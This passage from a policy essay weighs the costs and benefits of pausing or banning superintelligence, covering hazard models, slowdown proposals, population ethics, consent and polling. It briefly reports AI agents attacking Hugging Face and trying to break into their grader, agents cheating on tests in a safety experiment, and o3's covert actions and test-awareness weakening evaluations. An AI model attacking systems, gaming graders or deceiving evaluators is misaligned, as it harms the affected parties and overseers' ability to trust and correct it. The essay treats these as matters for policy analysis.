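The weak point of the analysis is the likelihood of such a breakthrough, for which Bostrom gives no probability. He considers a rapid fall in mortality unlikely just before superintelligence arrives, since new treatments need trials and then years to reach the whole world. If death rates did change suddenly then, he would expect them to rise, for example because weaker AI systems had spread the ability to make biological weapons. He finds a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. A ban lasting decades would create that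 situation, so his result is more useful to ban supporters than his own conclusions suggest.

### What a low limit would give up

Whether medicine would keep advancing under a ban depends on which models the law restricts. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which comes to fewer than 10²² operations. The MIRI draft treaty would still let anyone do that without permission. But ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers could train a successor only if the treaty's technical body granted an exemption, even though ESM3 can do little outside protein science.

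The general models behind the enzyme and mathematics results are much larger than either. A ban confined to systems that outperform everyone at nearly everything would leave those models in use and allow some further progress, so critics would have to base their case on benefits that only superintelligence could add. A ban that began at 10²⁴ operations would stop developers from training successors to these models. Ban supporters who cite AI's recent successes as proof that people don't need superintelligence should therefore not count results from general models if their proposal would forbid training more of them.

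The medical evidence is not enough to determine how much patients would lose under a low limit. Researchers have not compared how fast medicine advances with specialized tools alone and with both specialized tools and general models. The effects of the two are now hard to separate because scientists who use AlphaFold also use general models to write code and read papers. No one has yet shown that either kind of AI has lengthened anyone's life by slowing ageing.

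## How much safety each year of waiting buys

Even if medicine keeps advancing under a ban, some people will die waiting for cures that superintelligence might have brought sooner. In return, ban supporters mostly expect a safer launch. Calculations so far have usually assumed that research cuts launch risk by 10% a year. Most of the dispute over timing depends on that rate, which nobody has measured.

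Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50%. In Binder's model, where only humanity's survival counts and other dangers add 0.1% a year, the best wait is 117 years if research cuts launch risk by 2% a year, 38 years at 10%, and three years at 90%. In Bostrom's simplest formula, which counts the deaths of people now alive, the best wait is zero at 2%, about nine years at 10%, and less than two years at 90%. The two results differ by more than a century if safety progress is slow, but by little more than a year if it is fast.

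If safety research made no progress, it would make no sense to wait and then launch superintelligence anyway, because other dangers would add up in the meantime and the launch would get no safer. The only sensible choices would be to launch at once or never. Critics of a ban could take this as a reason to go ahead, while Yampolskiy, who thinks control is impossible, would take it as a reason for a permanent prohibition.

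### How Gan estimates the rate

Gan builds his model of a frontier laboratory around this unknown rate. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a period of 18 months at full speed. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. The laboratory normally uses half of that power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

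The hazard rate of catastrophe, here a loss of human control, is

*λ* = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger of having a model of the current ability in the world, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one, *v* is the speed of improvement, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves all later danger. Slowing down doesn't change the total danger from the steps, since the laboratory still takes them all, but it adds months of exposure to *h*. It therefore pays only if *S* grows enough in the meantime.

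Gan takes the rate at which *S* grows from an example by the AI Futures Project. The group put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development went at full speed, and at about 40% if independent assessors capped each company's risk. Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard each month for the pause to have that effect. After 12 months, 36% of that hazard is left, and the pause itself adds a little risk because the existing model is still running.

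This compounds to a reduction of about 64% a year, far more than the 10% in the earlier examples. The table extends the calculation to longer pauses and less productive research, keeping the 75% at full speed and Gan's figure of about 0.2% a month for the risk of standing still. Safety research gets its usual 5% of computing power.

| Later hazard removed per month | 1-year pause | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
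|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (Gan's fitted rate) | 40% | 18% | 3% | 3% |
| 4.2% (half as productive) | 57% | 41% | 14% | 6% |
| 0.9% (a tenth as productive) | 72% | 69% | 61% | 49% |
| Nothing | 76% | 76% | 78% | 81% |

At the fitted rate, a five-year pause reduces risk nearly as much as a longer one would, and most of the remaining 3% risk comes from the pause itself. At a tenth of that rate, the chance of catastrophe is still about 50% even with a ten-year pause.

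The top row isn't evidence that a short pause would work, because Gan chose its rate so that a one-year pause would reproduce the AI Futures Project's 40%. The group says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is and gives its figures "for the sake of example".

### Which promises a regulator could keep

Gan's more useful result is that regulators who don't know how productive safety research will be may make promises they can't keep. In his scenario, they promise to hold the combined monthly risk from three companies to at most 4.9% and to delay no stage by more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted rate, no policy can meet both limits, because producing the knowledge needed to make the final model safe enough would take too long. Giving safety research more computing power helps only a little, since moving all of it there multiplies the research's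 share by 20 but its output by only 2.7.

At 69% or more, a laboratory can keep both promises by doing a year of safety research first. That policy leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 13% of five years of AI services. Nearly all of that loss comes early, since customers get nothing until the final model is ready in month 30. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether any policy could keep both promises.

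If regulators had good enough evidence to be sure that safety research was at least as productive as the fitted rate, they could keep the risk of catastrophe at the same 8% with a learning period of only 7.5 months. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value instead of 13%.

Regulators who kept the risk ceiling but dropped the deadline would not know how long the wait would be. If safety research were half as productive as the fitted estimate, development would fall 25 months behind, and at a quarter, 52 months. If safety research produced nothing, the laboratory would have to stop for good once its models reached the ceiling, so a strict ceiling would amount to a permanent prohibition.

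The ceiling also does not, by itself, keep the total risk low. A laboratory that stayed at exactly 4.9% a month for 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The 8% figure is much lower because the laboratory stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

The case for slowing down became more prominent in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Today's models, he writes, are "an almost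 endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, which he says has made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and also tried to break into the system that was grading them. He fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the extra time for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), testing and more careful operations.

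Amodei doesn't claim to have measured how much safety a year would add, and he runs a company that would keep selling its models during the slowdown. His argument also partly supports a longer halt, because if researchers still have that much to learn from current models, they could study them for years without building stronger ones.

### Four ways to slow down

Amodei's first essay is mostly about who would check and coordinate a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, describes four ways to carry one out within the United States. The simplest, which the group sees as a stopgap, is a temporary pause during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers.

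Another option is to require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave about 5% for making models more capable. Safety research is hard to tell from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the 25%. A company that used that share to improve its models would be paying for research that its rivals got free.

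Another option is to let companies use AI models in their research only if the models finished training at least nine months earlier. The last option is to cap risk directly, for instance at 1% existential risk per company per month, with independent assessors inside each company estimating it. The group admits that this figure is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

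Gan tested versions of these rules in ten variants of his scenario that differ in how safety research works. He set each rule to delay development by about a year. The table shows how much each rule changed the probability of catastrophe.

| Rule | Least favourable variant | Most favourable variant |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with the freed computing power going to safety research | 21 points lower | 68 points lower |
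| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 15 points lower | 71 points lower |
| Older models only for AI research | 12 points higher | 36 points lower |
| Monthly cap on risk | 24 points higher | 74 points lower |

Rules that move computing power into safety research early are the most dependable. Restricting research to older models mainly adds time near the end, when models are already dangerous. If safety research produced nothing, requiring minimum shares of computing power for it would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the restriction to older models would raise it by 16.8, because the world would spend longer with dangerous systems and gain no protection. An early pause could still lower the probability by 4.7 points, but only because the laboratory would return with more hardware and pass through the dangerous stages faster.

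The AI Futures Project, by contrast, considers time late in AI development more valuable, because smarter AI systems could help with alignment and governance. It criticizes fixed shares for adding most of their delay at low levels of ability. In August the group's best guess at the ideal regime was the cap on risk. By December it argued that such a cap was not the right way to slow AI at that point, and it preferred limits on the computing power companies use for AI research.

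Any of these rules could provide only about a year of delay if the United States adopted it alone. The group estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it now learns from their models. The group thinks an international agreement could provide years or even decades of delay. On Gan's scale, a unilateral slowdown is long enough only if safety research is nearly as productive as the fitted rate implies.

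The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional slowdown. Policymakers would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research were likely to be dangerous. If a company's work passed that threshold, incentives would push its resources elsewhere, for example into new applications of existing AI. This keeps more of the benefits if the danger never appears, but the threshold has to come early enough to leave time for safety research.

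### Speed limits that change with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo study how to regulate a firm that learns about a technology's dangers while developing it, when regulators don't know what the firm will learn. Limiting development now preserves the option of halting it later if the technology proves too dangerous. A limit that adjusts over time gives regulators a guarantee that holds however the firm learns and whatever its goals. Under the paper's conditions, it is also the only such rule that regulators would not later want to abandon.

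This favours a moving limit over either a fixed ban or no limit. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They also assume that people learn something from further development. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call for a six-month pause looked premature in hindsight, since stronger models had done little harm and people had learned a great deal from them.

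On 30 November Amodei proposed his own speed limit. A company that developed a significantly stronger model could not use it to improve later models for 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic said it would voluntarily try a 14-day wait. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated for the AI Futures Project that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and the 14-day wait by about four weeks. Lifland also calculated that Anthropic's six-week delay to one large training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

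These measures fall well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. If each month of delay removed 8.3% of later hazard, as Gan assumes, a delay of three and a half to five months would reduce the risk from 75% to about 60%.

### Whether safety research is speeding up

The strongest evidence that AI can accelerate safety research comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. People would face the same problem with a system smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

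The agents' best method worked less well elsewhere, scoring 0.94 on new mathematics problems but 0.47 on coding. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than those in the experiment. Anthropic had also chosen a problem with a single score that a computer could check, and some agents still tried to cheat, for example by running code against tests instead of learning from the teacher. Much of alignment has no score like this, so the experiment shows that AI can greatly speed up some safety research, but not that launch risk falls any faster.

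AI also speeds up the research that makes models more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, capability research becomes 28 times faster over the 18 months while safety research does not speed up, so three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. If AI accelerated both kinds of research equally, a pause on capability research that let AI agents keep working on safety might achieve far more in a year than past experience suggests. That would be the best case for Amodei's position, but nobody has compared the two rates.

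Models are also becoming harder to assess, which makes safety progress harder to measure. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained the o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the fall. If a model behaves better because it notices the test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

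Independent evaluators have more access to companies than before, but the AI Futures Project notes that the risk report by METR, a leading evaluator, gives no numerical estimate of risk. Regulators therefore can't yet tell whether last year's safety research cut the hazard by 60%, by 5% or not at all.

### Study the system, or solve the theory first

Amodei's view implies that most of the time gained by an early ban would be wasted. If researchers have to study systems close to superintelligence, a ban that stopped development at today's level would leave them working on the wrong models, and the best time to pause would be later. Most people who have written plans for a pause at least partly agree. The AI Futures Project, for instance, is confident that development should be slowed aggressively once AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to start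 slowing it now.

Lifland works on such plans but doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", even if companies used AI to speed up safety research. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate with China. If Scher and colleagues are right that practice on weaker systems will not prepare anyone for the hardest problems, researchers would need a theory good enough to work on the first attempt.

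Critics of this position can point out that MIRI itself spent about two decades on the theory of how to align a superintelligence, then concluded in 2024 that such research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Supporters can reply that only a few dozen people ever worked on it, and that the research running late is a reason to ask for more time. Neither side can infer from this record how much a century of well-funded theory would achieve, so the expectation that decades would be enough is as much a guess as Gan's 8.3% a month.

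thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, identifies a weakness in Amodei's position. He accepts that careful work solves most safety problems with today's systems, but says that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that the same approach will make much stronger systems safe. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for that.

Gan's model allows a rough test of how much the disagreement matters for when to pause. He assumes that safety research triples in productivity as models improve and that half of the earlier knowledge loses its value. Both assumptions favour Amodei's claim that researchers need to study advanced systems. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the start of the 18 months to just after the middle, but this lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. With either assumption alone, waiting gains almost nothing. Even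 if later research is better, an early pause therefore wastes little in his model, because it protects every stage that follows.

Gan's result doesn't extend to a pause that starts years before the period he models, which begins when AI can already automate software engineering. If that is several years off, the safety knowledge gained in the pause might lose much more than half its value by then. His assumptions also don't cover the case that worries Scher and colleagues, in which nearly all of that knowledge fails at once when a system becomes able to resist correction.

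### What researchers would have to measure

Gan concludes that regulators most need to know how much safety research reduces hazard, and how well that knowledge carries over to stronger models. Measuring the second would do more to show which of the two views is right. Researchers could take a safety method developed on one generation of models, apply it unchanged to the next few generations, and measure how much of its effect remained. Because a model's good behaviour in tests could hide a failure, a separate team could secretly train dangerous tendencies into some of the models and see whether the method still found or removed them.

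If the method kept nearly all of its effect from one generation of models to the next, safety research on today's models would be worth doing now, and a pause of a few years could be enough. If it lost half its effect with each generation, little would be left after four or five, and researchers would have to work close to the dangerous system, as Amodei expects. If it suddenly stopped working at some level of ability, that would support those who want the theory first, and regulators would know where to stop.

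Much of this work could continue under a ban, because companies already have several generations of models and could test old methods on newer ones. Building a record of the results might take a year or two. But even a steady trend across all existing generations would not settle the dispute with Scher and colleagues, because none of those models could have overpowered its testers.

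## Whose lives count, and who may accept the risk

Even people who agree on launch risk and the rate of safety progress could disagree by decades about when to launch superintelligence, because the best date also depends on whose lives they count. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In his 2026 paper on timing, he counted only people already alive, and in most of his models the best delay is short.

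### Why a small cut in risk can justify a long delay

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the part of the universe that humanity might settle. Even on his most cautious assumptions, each second of delay would forgo a hundred trillion potential lives. He still concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it.

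Suppose the future could last *T* years and would be about equally good throughout. Delaying it by *d* years loses a share *d*/*T* of its value, and lowering the chance of extinction by Δ*p* gains a share Δ*p*. The delay is worthwhile if *d* is less than Δ*p* × *T*. If *T* is a billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to ten million years, the figure Bostrom gave.

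Other dangers would almost certainly end civilization before then, which is why the best wait in Binder's model was only 38 years with Stern's estimate of those dangers. A wait of that length would still allow a halt of several decades.

Olle Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) shows how much the expected number of deaths depends on whom one counts. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, considers a one-in-a-million chance that an AI model kills everyone. That is 8,000 expected deaths if one counts only the eight billion people alive, and ten billion if one counts the 10¹⁶ people who Bostrom thinks could live on Earth in future. Häggström hesitates to rely on such sums because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. That disagreement matters little for superintelligence,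 where most of the disputed risk estimates are one percent or higher. He also now considers future generations "an impractical detour", since AI might kill everyone alive by 2030.

### Why the same view counts against a ban that never ends

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. *Existential Risks* (2002) also includes "crunches", in which people survive but never develop much further. One example is a religious or ecological movement that comes to rule the world, stops technological progress, and uses advanced surveillance to prevent revolts. Bostrom later called this kind of outcome permanent stagnation. A worldwide ban on superintelligence that lasted forever would qualify if humanity needed superintelligence to achieve most of its potential.

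Whether that condition holds is the main point of disagreement. Let *s* be the value of a future without superintelligence, as a share of the value of a future with a safe one. Leaving other dangers aside, never launching is better than launching at risk *p* only if *s* is greater than 1 − *p*. A permanent ban is therefore better at any launch risk above 50% if *s* is a half, but only above 99.9% if *s* is a thousandth. The choice of *s* is a value judgment that no experiment will settle. Someone who thinks most of the possible value lies in settling galaxies with superintelligent help will put *s* near zero. Someone who thinks a million years of good human lives on Earth would be nearly as valuable as anything else will put it near one, and can then support a permanent ban at a launch risk of a few per cent.

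A long delay avoids most of this dispute. If people waited until launch risk had fallen from 10% to 1%, they would keep 99% of the best possible future, less whatever they lost to other dangers in the meantime. That is better than launching at 10%, and better than never launching unless *s* is very close to one. In 2002 Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction and advised against letting them dominate strategy. But he said people should reconsider them if technological development slowed substantially, which a strict global ban might cause.

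The same paper anticipates Bostrom's recent work. He noted that many people want a good future to include themselves. If that is part of what makes a future desirable, he wrote, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would count as a major existential risk, because almost everyone now alive would be dead by then. He left the question open.

### A deal that kills 97% of people

In the simplest model in Bostrom's 2026 paper, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch, so launching raises life expectancy at any launch risk below 97%. Bostrom notes in a footnote that launch risk can also represent the expected share of people who die.

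A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper took the footnote literally. Suppose superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, which is more than 40, so the deal is good by the model's arithmetic. Most people would call it mass murder. The commenter also argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse than this deal for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the deal would leave about 240 million survivors who could rebuild, while a lost gamble would leave nobody. Choosing the survivors at random or keeping families together would not make the deal acceptable.

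Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. It ignores how gains are distributed and that people may value each extra year less than the one before. He said he built the later models to account for some of these factors. He also thought that killing a random part of humanity might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the statistics were identical. Such a lottery would also leave people with extremely unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would count against it.

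The table shows how far Bostrom's main refinements lower the 97% if the only choice is between launching now and never launching. It uses his discount rate, gain in quality of life and degree of risk aversion, and the last row is approximate.

| Assumption | Highest launch risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% |
| Each extra year counts for less than the one before | 93% |
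| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| Same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | 72% |
| All three together | about 60% |

Risk aversion makes little difference in Bostrom's analysis because he uses a mild value, 0.26, from health economics. Someone with that value would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in order to double their remaining life. Yet Bostrom says that few people would take that bet at 50%, which is not much worse than 40%. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of death to double their remaining life should refuse a launch at any risk above 42%, even with no discounting. If their limit was 1%, they should refuse at any risk above 5%.

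A better figure for risk aversion would therefore remove most of the extreme results, but it would not answer the commenter's objection. Like Jones's calculations, all of Bostrom's models treat a 60% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 60% of people. The refinements change the percentage at which the deal becomes worth taking, but they keep this equivalence.

The commenter also made this point about the timing models. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. With that launch date, the average person could expect to live 774 more years. With a 50-year wait, launch risk would be under 4%, but the average person could expect to live 414 more years, because so many people would die before the launch. The longer wait lowers average life expectancy by 360 years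 and the chance of extinction at launch by 28 percentage points.

Anyone who values humanity's survival, apart from the lives of people now alive, at about 1,300 years of life per living person should prefer the longer wait. That equals roughly 140 billion lives of ordinary length, which is slightly more than the number of people ever born but only about 1/70,000 of the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate. Even a very small concern for future generations would therefore overturn the result.

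His distinction between killing and letting technology advance has some force for a government deciding whether to forbid a launch, but less for the company that launches, which would be imposing the risk itself.

### What people want besides a longer life

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and ignores most of what they care about, including their children, later generations and the world carrying on without them. He suspects that if you asked the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would not even say 1% and would think the question was mad. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be in more of a hurry than most people.

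That is a guess about the average person, not a survey. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. This covers only people alive now. In the forum discussion, he accepted that people also don't want the world to end, and said this belonged in an analysis from the impersonal view, which he had "lamely" put off.

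Bostrom also told the forum that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more complex view and thinks it useful to study the components one at a time, noting that his earlier papers had isolated the impersonal view in the same way. Häggström regards this as a way of making reckless recommendations while keeping the option to disown them. That is too harsh on the models, whose assumptions are explicit, but it is a fairer criticism of the conclusion, where Bostrom calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that this holds only if future generations are left out. When a forum user predicted that people would quote the paper without its caveats, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

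Forum participants also argued about how much ordinary people care about the distant future. One side cited falling birth rates and rising carbon emissions as evidence that they care little. The other replied that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if the living were happy until they died.

A 2019 experiment by Schubert, Caviola and Faber is better evidence. They gave British participants a version of Parfit's comparison between no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Only 23% thought that going from 80% to everyone was a greater loss than going from none to 80%. But among participants told to assume that survivors would have a very long future, much better than the present, 77% thought so. This suggests that most people adopt Parfit's view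 only when they picture what extinction would destroy. If so, telling people how good life with superintelligence could be might make them more careful about launching it.

### Old and young, poor and comfortable

Even among people now alive, the best launch date for one person may be a bad date for another. The table applies Bostrom's simplest timing formula to people with different numbers of years left to live, assuming that launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

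| Years of life left without superintelligence | Launch risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | none |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 20 | 32% | 4 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 13% | 13 years |

A patient with two years to live should want a launch today at a 50% risk, while a student should want to wait more than a decade. The formula probably understates this gap because it assumes that a person's chance of dying stays the same every year. A healthy 20-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next decade and could wait longer than the last row shows.

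Poverty has a similar effect. If people discount later years by 3%, someone whose life would be no better after a launch should stop waiting at a risk of 15%, while someone whose life would become ten times better should stop at 32%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure.

Many philosophers and economists hold the prioritarian view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because badly off people have less to lose and more to gain, and the sick and elderly can't wait for better odds. In a population where half the people have ten years left and half have sixty, the best wait is just over four years if everyone's interests count equally. If the interests of the people with ten years left count double,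 the best wait falls to about two and a half years.

Bostrom says that people in poor countries can expect to die sooner on average than people in rich countries, and so have less time to wait, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and he says the difference in age narrows the gap in remaining years but does not close it.

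The argument also depends on whether people are worse off for having few years left or for having lived few years so far. The first view gives the old the stronger claim and moves the best launch date earlier, while the second gives the young the stronger claim. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the child has a better claim just for having lived fewer years.

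He prefers to compare whole lifespans, which gives the two patients equal claims. On this view, people now around 80 would have the strongest claim in rich countries, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer than most newborns will. That again favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the pattern harder to work out, and he leaves the question open.

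### The full cup

The conclusion changes if a life can be complete. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. Most of the 1,400 years then no longer count in favour of a launch, although a better quality of life still does. The old have little at stake, while the young have the most to lose because a failed launch would kill them before their lives were complete. A prioritarian would now give the interests of the young extra weight.

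Suppose a 20-year-old has an 80% chance of reaching 70 without superintelligence. Even if a successful launch guaranteed she would reach 70, launching today would improve her chances only if the risk of it killing her were below 20%. She would also lose very little by waiting ten years while researchers reduced that risk.

Bostrom thinks people who hold the full cup view confuse old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now come with it. He sees no reason why years after 70 should stop being valuable if people regained their health and their friends and family also lived on. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live.

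The study is good evidence against the view that extra years have no value after 70. But its patients were holding on to months of life, so it doesn't show that a person's eleventh century would be worth as much as their first, which is close to what the 1,400-year figure assumes. The study is compatible with a milder view, in which extra years keep some value but steadily less. That view amounts to stronger risk aversion than Bostrom's 0.26.

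### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Launching superintelligence could improve most people's prospects and still be wrong if nobody had asked them. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström writes that companies building advanced AI, by contrast, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

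Informed consent in medicine lets each patient refuse. Häggström doesn't think this can work for a technology that affects everyone, because one person's refusal would stop any large project. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that an arrangement some people cannot opt out of should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would need elections centred on AI risk and voters who understood the subject. In his reply to Bostrom, he calls the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum.

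People set very different limits on the extinction risk they would accept. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a risk of up to 2% from continued AI development because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because after 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

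Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, an omission Häggström calls "shockingly elitist". A forum user similarly objected that the surgery analogy seemed to have a planner deciding for the patient. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that studying the tradeoffs can inform that decision, whoever ought to make it. He added that the real decision about superintelligence would probably not come from a fully legitimate process, so it was more useful to ask how people might influence it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the analysis, but it gives no one permission to act on the results. The analogy also remains flawed, because developing superintelligence would expose people who refuse the risk as well as those who accept it.

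Critics of a ban can say that it also requires consent, and nobody has asked dying patients whether they agree to a long halt. But majority rule would do little for these patients. About half the world's people are younger than 31, and most people are not close to death, so a worldwide vote would probably favour a later launch than a prioritarian would choose. Majority rule is also hard to apply, because billions of people live in countries without free elections. It fits a conditional prohibition but not a permanent one, which would leave the majority no way to agree later. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* already makes strong public support one of its conditions for lifting a prohibition.

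### What polls have found

Häggström believes that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. Polls from 2025 support him, although campaigners paid for the polls with the most direct questions.

In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, the group that later drafted the British bill. Time magazine reported that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and published the results around the time of its Statement. In that survey, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% includes supporters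 of both conditional and permanent prohibition, so it doesn't measure how many would keep a ban after researchers had solved the safety problem.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup ran the survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. The question was about AI in general, and the downside it mentioned, slower development, is much vaguer than losing a cure for cancer.

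None of these results comes from a question that asked people to weigh a specific chance of extinction against a specific medical gain, which is the choice in Bostrom's models. Pollsters could describe a superintelligence that would cure most diseases and ask respondents to choose between launching it now at a 10% risk of extinction, launching it in 20 years at a 2% risk, and never launching it. They could then compare the answers of people over 70 with those of people under 30.

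## Whether a ban could be lifted, and what harm it could do

A conditional prohibition allows a later launch only if somebody eventually lifts it. In his 2026 paper on timing, Nick Bostrom lists ways a pause in AI development could backfire, including that a short moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", perhaps through repeated extensions that nobody ever calls permanent. If this risk is real, the arguments against a permanent ban also count against a conditional one, in proportion to the chance that it becomes permanent.

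### How a temporary ban could become permanent

One mechanism is procrastination. People discount something unpleasant far more steeply when it is imminent than when it is distant. Bostrom's example is someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Explaining that hesitation by ordinary discounting would require a rate of about 50% a minute. Officials might likewise put off a launch when its date arrived, and do the same at every later date.

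Postponement could also continue without anyone being inconsistent. If the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, waiting for decades is in their own interest. After those decades, a new cohort will have replaced them and will have its own reasons to wait.

Bostrom's simplest formula gives limited support to this second worry, because the launch risk it recommends does not depend on the date. In the earlier example, where launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, successors with as many years left to live as people have today would also launch once the risk fell to 19%. If medicine had given them 160 years, they would wait until it fell to 5%, about 22 years after the start. The delay would last forever only if officials kept postponing the launch after the risk reached the recommended level, or insisted on a level of safety that research never reaches.

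Stigma could make a ban outlast its purpose. Bostrom thinks this is less likely if a moratorium comes from pragmatic technical officials than if it comes from a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence disreputable. A politician who has told voters for twenty years that the technology would kill them will find it hard to propose building it.

Lastly, a ban could become permanent because no competitors remain. When a leading company slows down to take precautions, its pause ends once a rival catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, but development continues abroad. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would stop development everywhere, so no rival's progress would create pressure to lift it. Bostrom therefore thinks the kind of ban that MIRI and many other supporters want is the most likely to become permanent.

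### Four earlier moratoria

| Moratorium | Dates | Exit condition | Who could lift it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | The scientists who had agreed to it | Safety rules replaced it |
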